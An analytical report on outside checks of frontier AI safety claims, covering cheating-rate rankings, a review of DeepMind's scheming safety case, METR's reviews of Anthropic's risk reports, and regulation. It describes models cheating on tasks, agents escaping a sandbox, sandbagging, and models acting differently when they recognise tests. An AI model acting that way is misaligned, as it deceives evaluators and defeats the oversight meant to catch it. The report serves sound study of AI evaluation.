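| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, a spread too wide to be explained by chance. Buyers could not have learned this from tests that each developer designed for itself. The smaller gaps are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". Even the model with the lowest rate would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 similar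 tasks.

The results do not show which safety methods work, because Gray Swan tests finished models and has no versions built without those methods for comparison. Astra's low rate could reflect a particular method, better training in general, or scenarios that happen to suit the model.

Other outside tests give quite different rates. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and the next best model had a 39% chance, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran five older models 475 times each on hacking tasks and caught all five models cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Each percentage therefore describes a model on one test. CheatBench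 and Gray Swan agree on some of the ranking, with Opus 5.5 near the top and Grok near the bottom, and that agreement is more informative than the percentages.

Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models did worse than the best models on cheating, but two of them were the hardest for attackers to hijack.

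Gray Swan considers cheating on low-stakes tasks a sign of larger problems when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic published research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. But nobody has shown how much real harm a developer would prevent by cutting its model's score from 8% to 0.8%.

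Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. It publishes its results in full, so outsiders can check the averages. But the test items are private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the scenarios are realistic or whether Gray Swan has counted carelessness as cheating.

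## Google DeepMind's safety case: review from public documents

Gray Swan can measure how often a model cheats in 25 scenarios, but someone still has to use results like these to argue for a decision about using the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews that safety case, relying almost entirely on public documents.

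### How a safety case is built

Engineers use safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where no single trial can show whether the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues put the tolerable chance of failure for systems that could cause severe harm at around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers therefore combine tests with design calculations, inspections and operating records, and they need an argument for how this evidence together shows that the system is safe.

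Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual parts: claims that are either true or false, evidence that establishes facts, and arguments that connect the two. An invented case for the lift in an office building might look like this:

| Part | In the lift example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lift car will not fall |
| Context | The car carries up to eight people and has a yearly inspection |
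| Sub-claims | The ropes can hold the car; if they break, the emergency brake will stop it |
| Argument | The car can fall only if the ropes break and the brake also fails |
| Evidence | Load tests on the ropes and drop tests of the brake |

Suppose a lift's ropes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in a given year, and its brake fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a fall is 1 in 10 million a year. But damp in the shaft could rust both. If the brake failed 1 time in 10 when the ropes broke, the chance of a fall would be 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times higher.

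Safety engineers call the rust problem a defeater, meaning a reason the argument might fail. The lift's owner could answer it with a rust inspection or by narrowing the claim to lifts in dry shafts.

A safety case is harder to write for AI. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Its behaviour also changes with its instructions, tools and updates, so the context does not stay fixed.

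### What DeepMind claimed

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument that an AI developer could make. One is that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind made this kind of argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company therefore did not have to prove that the model had no such aims, which would have been harder.

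DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth means getting past human oversight, and awareness means finding and using facts about where and how the model is running. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. DeepMind supported the first premise with other researchers' work and its own analysis of threats, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness.

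### The reviewers and their method

The review team had six people, who each worked about a day a week for three months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

Besides the safety case, the reviewers had DeepMind's general safety framework, a DeepMind paper on its approach to AI safety, and the "model card" that summarises Gemini 2.5 Pro. British lawmakers had already complained that this card was minimal and late, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The company also clarified for the reviewers what its main claim meant and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review.

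To avoid influencing one another, the reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and worked out for themselves how an AI used inside Google could cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

The reviewers followed a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for a safety case so complete that no credible doubt could change its conclusion. Reviewers check every claim and every step of the argument for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong. The developer then has to answer each one, narrow the claim, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an earlier paper on the method (2025), recommends using both internal and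 outside challengers, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers' co-authors, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers' good opinion of the method is not independent.

Two reviewers each reviewed one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), ten of which DeepMind had already raised in its own paper. Disclosing them is to the company's credit but does not resolve them. DeepMind still said the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

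### What they found

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only harm through scheming. A model could also cause harm by mistake or by helping a criminal. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the paper, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

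The premise about stealth depended on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues disputed this claim by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

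The CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim, but Knight Capital's error does not, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, and DeepMind's main concern was deliberate sabotage, but nobody can assume that checks which missed a disastrous mistake would stop deliberate harm.

The reviewers also doubted that a model would need both abilities to cause harm. Staff may give a model much of the information it would otherwise have to discover, so a lack of awareness might not stop it. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities.

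The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as only about three distinct tests. DeepMind had also tested mainly the language model, which the reviewers' diagram shows as one of 11 components of a deployed system, along with memory, tools and human overseers.

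A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model with the ability fails the tests by accident 5% of the time, and a model without it always fails. A failure is then 20 times as likely from the model without the ability, so Kaur's likelihood ratio is 20. If the capable model also has a 30% chance of failing deliberately, it fails 33.5% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), and the ratio drops to about three.

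Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not proving that its model wasn't sandbagging. Proof is too much to ask, but developers can take steps to draw out a model's best performance, and the reviewers found no such steps in the safety case.

### Which decisions the case could support

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh on a research paper but right for anyone who wants to rely on the case when deploying a model. Google said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it used the same tests as an additional way of assessing misalignment, but had not tied them to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

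After the review, the case still gives some reason to worry less about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is too weak to justify giving the model broad access to Google's systems, and it provides little evidence about harm from mistakes or misuse. It also cannot support safety claims about later models for long. DeepMind limited it to immediate successors within four months, and developers have a reason to improve some of the abilities DeepMind tested for, because they also make a model more useful.

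The reviewers' objections do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Many concern missing information, such as a record of possible hazards or a description of how staff oversee the model, which DeepMind may have had but not published. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise finds significant limitations in alignment researchers' attempts to borrow from safety engineering.

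### What public documents can and cannot settle

Because DeepMind wrote out its premises, outsiders could check whether the conclusion followed and whether the cited work supported it. They could have checked much less if DeepMind had published only a table of test scores. The reviewers found, for example, that one paper DeepMind cited on the need for awareness also described failures that don't require awareness.

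But a clear argument can rest on weak evidence, and the reviewers had no raw data to check how strong the evidence was. They could not inspect the model's full test records or see whether oversight worked inside Google. DeepMind had released its tests, so outsiders could try running them on a public model, but the reviewers did not report doing so. Rerunning the tests would still not show how Google's staff used the model or responded to warnings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information, and argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public material.

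The reviewers' recommendations would address much of this:

- **Access:** trusted reviewers should ideally run tests themselves, read the records and watch the safeguards operate. At a minimum, they need detailed descriptions of the system and its use, sample records, and examples of failures.
- **Timing:** developers should say when a case expires and which changes require a new review. They should also answer reviewers' challenges over several rounds.
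- **Disclosure:** developers should publish the argument, its assumptions and at least some of the evidence. If they withhold sensitive details, they should say what role the missing evidence plays and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

A single round took four person-months, which is a long time for a company under pressure to release a product. With closer contact, the reviewers say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. They leave open whether a faster review is possible. (METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with inside access.)

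Barrett and colleagues record no reply from DeepMind to their findings, but the company changed its approach days before their review came out. The new warning level for stealth in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower bar than the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers had recommended lowering the bar, but there is no evidence that they prompted the change. Models that reach this level get periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside Google. The company requires a full safety case only at higher levels of capability, and its own governance bodies decide whether to accept the risk.

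Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report, in which Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the new warning level. Google can therefore hardly argue that Argon is safe because it lacks stealth and awareness. Google has to show that its monitoring and other safeguards work, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

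## Anthropic's risk reports: outside review with growing access

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the dangers its own models pose. For these reviews, METR saw much of the kind of evidence that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. Its access grew substantially over the period, but Anthropic also came to withhold far more of the important evidence from the public.

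METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation, according to METR's *Updates*. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It has no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### The first two reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a model acting by itself, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or deliberately doing poor safety research. It also gave three general reasons for reassurance about Claude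 Opus 4, the main model it covered: the model was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous the model was. METR also interviewed staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the verdict would depend. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

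METR agreed that the risk was low. The final version of its review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Some of the remaining issues were about logic. For example, Anthropic had treated Opus 4's weakness against attackers' tricks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that a model can be easy to fool and still be capable. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly because it thought Opus 4 might have bad tendencies that never appeared in the written reasoning testers read, though it considered this unlikely.

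Anthropic decided what to cut from its own report and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked where each one was, and that its stated reasons of preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets justified them. The only cuts that mattered to METR's verdict were about how the models differed from one another and from their predecessors, and readers could not check those details.

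The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received an unredacted report and also used its own measurements of the model (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published a review of each version and recommended the review of the original. This was a good decision because a review of the corrected version alone would have hidden how much help Anthropic had needed.

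METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have detected that Anthropic was testing its behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently as a result, like the participants in the MDMA trials who could tell what they had taken. Training could have taught it to be careful in situations that look like tests, even if it has no hidden plan.

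Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The tester will then see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of tests. Over 300 tests, the chance of a clean result is

0.996^300 ≈ 30%

If a model with a 2% failure rate recognised none of 300 tests, its chance of passing them all would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If it did pass them all, the rule of three would seem to put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. But if it recognised 240 of the tests, only the other 60 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the limit should be about 5%. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, or which ones.

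In one respect the problem is easier to fix than in the MDMA trials. The drug's effects revealed to participants which group they were in, whereas a model usually recognises a test because the scenario looks artificial. Testers can make scenarios more realistic or study records of ordinary work. They can also look for signs that a model has recognised a test, much as Lykos asked participants to guess their group, but a model may recognise a test without showing any sign.

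METR partly addressed the problem by looking at real use. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence comes too late to inform a decision about release, and it covers only the failures that someone notices. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

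### May 2026: a weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

The harshest of the five is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people could respond. Anthropic shared some non-public material with METR for the review.

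Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

To see why these faults matter, suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether its model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. If they are a random sample of the staff, up to about 14% of all staff might still say yes. A bigger sample would lower that figure, but it would still measure only what employees believe, and they could all be wrong in the same way. The survey is therefore a surrogate endpoint for what the model can do. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether the model can do 5% of a researcher's job or 80%.

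METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In the invented survey, that would mean 19 people said no and one didn't answer. Correcting this barely changes the statistics, raising the upper limit from about 13.9% to 14.6%. But the missing person might have said yes, and a single yes from someone who works closely with the model would be a reason to investigate. The mistake also suggests that nobody checked a small table carefully.

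The most important fault was in the argument, where Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A model that cannot replace anyone might still let a team work twice as fast. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would show progress earlier.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. By then, however, its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

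These two judgements are consistent, because a conclusion can be true even if the evidence offered for it doesn't support it. For example, if someone says a bridge is safe because nobody has complained about it, an engineer who has load-tested the bridge can reject that reasoning and still believe the bridge is safe.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model can automate a field of research. A weak survey might have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which would lower the probability from 50% to 44%. Good tests might have a ratio of 0.05 and, if they are independent of the survey, would lower the probability further to about 4%. If METR throws out the survey, the probability is still only about 5%, because nearly all the evidence came from the tests.

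A drug regulator might have had to refuse an application like this one, but METR was not deciding whether to grant a licence, so it could fill the gap with its own evidence. Its answer was probably more accurate as a result, but the company's argument remained weak, and a company can reuse a weak argument for a stronger model, when the conclusion may no longer be true. METR's main finding in November was the partial speed-up that Anthropic had overlooked in February.

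As in March, METR published reviews of both the original report and a revised version. METR does not specify in its summaries of the March and May reviews whether Anthropic could have blocked them.

### October 2026: an unused veto

Anthropic did have that power for the October review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report. Anthropic had claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The three METR reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

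Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions. They say they changed some wording and clarified some points after its comments, but didn't change any of their conclusions. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A veto can distort the record even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism. The public also can't tell how many critical reviews a company has blocked, just as doctors can't learn about failed drug trials that nobody registered.

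### The new terms

On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced different terms for future work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. The six are not allowed to share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

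Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None so far |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

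Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, does not meet the last condition while it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

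Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison against the company. He argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people with an employee's access will struggle to read everything they receive. His objection is a good reason not to treat METR's silence about some part of the company as approval, but it doesn't undermine what the six do find. A more basic difference is that bank examiners are appointed by regulators and have legal backing, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

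### November 2026: more access and more redactions

METR had started its November work earlier under a separate agreement, so that work did not follow the new terms. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive.

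In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its assessment of the speed-up, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate rests partly on an index of many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it considered that figure very uncertain.

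Staff surveys were again of little use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little thought into them. Faster work by one person also doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company as much. If programming takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

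The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the same subject as the May review, but for the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But Anthropic had said those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, and METR thought they plausibly already had.

Anthropic sets that threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. The threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare, so a model can cross it before becoming dangerous. METR's two findings therefore do not conflict.

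METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez gives the clearest example in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic wrote in the report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.1, and few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

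The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so the private numbers did not show whether the models had crossed the threshold. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, a result that close should count as a crossing unless the company can show otherwise. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. It based this partly on what it expects from its next models, and it was still evaluating the implications.

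### What the redactions left

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the speed-up, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

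His second reason is strong for details of how Anthropic trains its models but weaker for the size of the speed-up, because knowing that figure would not show a rival how to achieve it. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. Separate figures for each stage of training might show rivals where to invest, so some of those redactions may be justified, but readers have to take that on trust too.

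Outsiders could not fully check the estimate because Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence. Rodriguez describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord read the test scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twice-as-fast estimate more seriously. Ord could be right about the scores and METR still right about the speed-up, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing that evidence.

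Some independent evidence supports METR's result. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected his own check using public data to cast doubt on the result, but it convinced him. Anthropic's later statement about its threshold also supports METR, and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate that problem to investors.

### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, SE Gyges raised three objections to evaluators of this kind: the developer chooses its reviewer, the two have social ties, and the developer can revoke access. All three still apply under the October terms.

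METR's funding partly addresses the first objection. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it. However, AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it relies on for both research and evaluations. Even without paying reviewers, a company could also favour those whose general outlook it shares.

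Anthropic and METR have social ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. He previously helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, which in 2022 recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre where METR's team then worked. These ties don't show that anyone at METR softened a verdict, but even honest reviewers can be biased.

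METR's defenders can cite two findings as evidence of its independence. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November, two weeks before the flotation, it said the company had understated an important trend. A reviewer who wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published either finding. METR's agreement in all five reviews that the risk was low is much weaker evidence of independence, because a captive reviewer would have agreed, and so would an independent one if the risk really was low.

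The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. If it did so after a critical review, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic would look bad. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep its word, but the risk of losing access also gives METR a reason to save its harshest criticism for matters worth that risk. FDA inspectors could examine Lykos's trial sites without the company's goodwill, but METR has no such right at Anthropic, and the White House accord that Anthropic signed in September is also voluntary.

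Someone other than Anthropic's managers could choose the reviewer. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, was authorised to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A reviewer chosen by the trust would be more independent of the managers, though the trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance. For the November findings, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full report and have experts they choose check METR's reasoning, without publishing the details that Anthropic wants to keep from its rivals.

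## Frontier AI rules: who can refuse a developer's safety claim

METR can criticise Anthropic's risk reports, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, determine whether anyone else can. Three sets of rules matter most to the large US developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement from September 2026. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer powerful general-purpose models in Europe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety plans.

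| | White House accord | EU rules for the most powerful models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer make a safety claim? | No, it promises internal controls | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, in public |
| Must an outsider check it? | Yes, by voluntary promise | Usually, if the developer signed the code of practice | No |
| Can anyone block release? | No | Not in advance, but the European Commission can order limits or withdrawal | No |
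| Can the developer appeal? | There is no decision to appeal | Yes, to the EU's courts | It can contest a penalty in court |

### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from the other three layers.

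The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone publishes the results. Nor does it specify what directors must do about a serious finding, so a company could hire an evaluator, receive an alarming report, pass it to the directors and release the model anyway.

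On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor can't test whether a control works until the company has stated what the control should achieve, so the first audits may reveal little.

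The accord may still lead to binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force created on 4 October also has 120 days from that date to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

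The US government can also stop a frontier model quickly through export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic suspended access to two models because of these controls on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But export-control law was not written for weighing a developer's safety evidence, and a company in that position has no set test to pass.

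### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU regulates "high-risk" AI systems separately from general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those sold for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The maker must show before sale that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, though in most cases the maker does the assessment itself. Outside bodies must assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

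The rules for general-purpose models follow a different timetable. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission may reject the argument. The developer of a model in this group must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

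Most developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework and then, for each new model, a report close to a safety case, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

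The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its review before releasing the model. People can therefore use an unproven model while the Commission decides whether to act. The arrangement resembles the FTC's, except that the regulator receives the evidence without having to ask for it. If the Commission is dissatisfied, it can demand more information, test the model itself or through experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

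### California: publish a plan and keep to it

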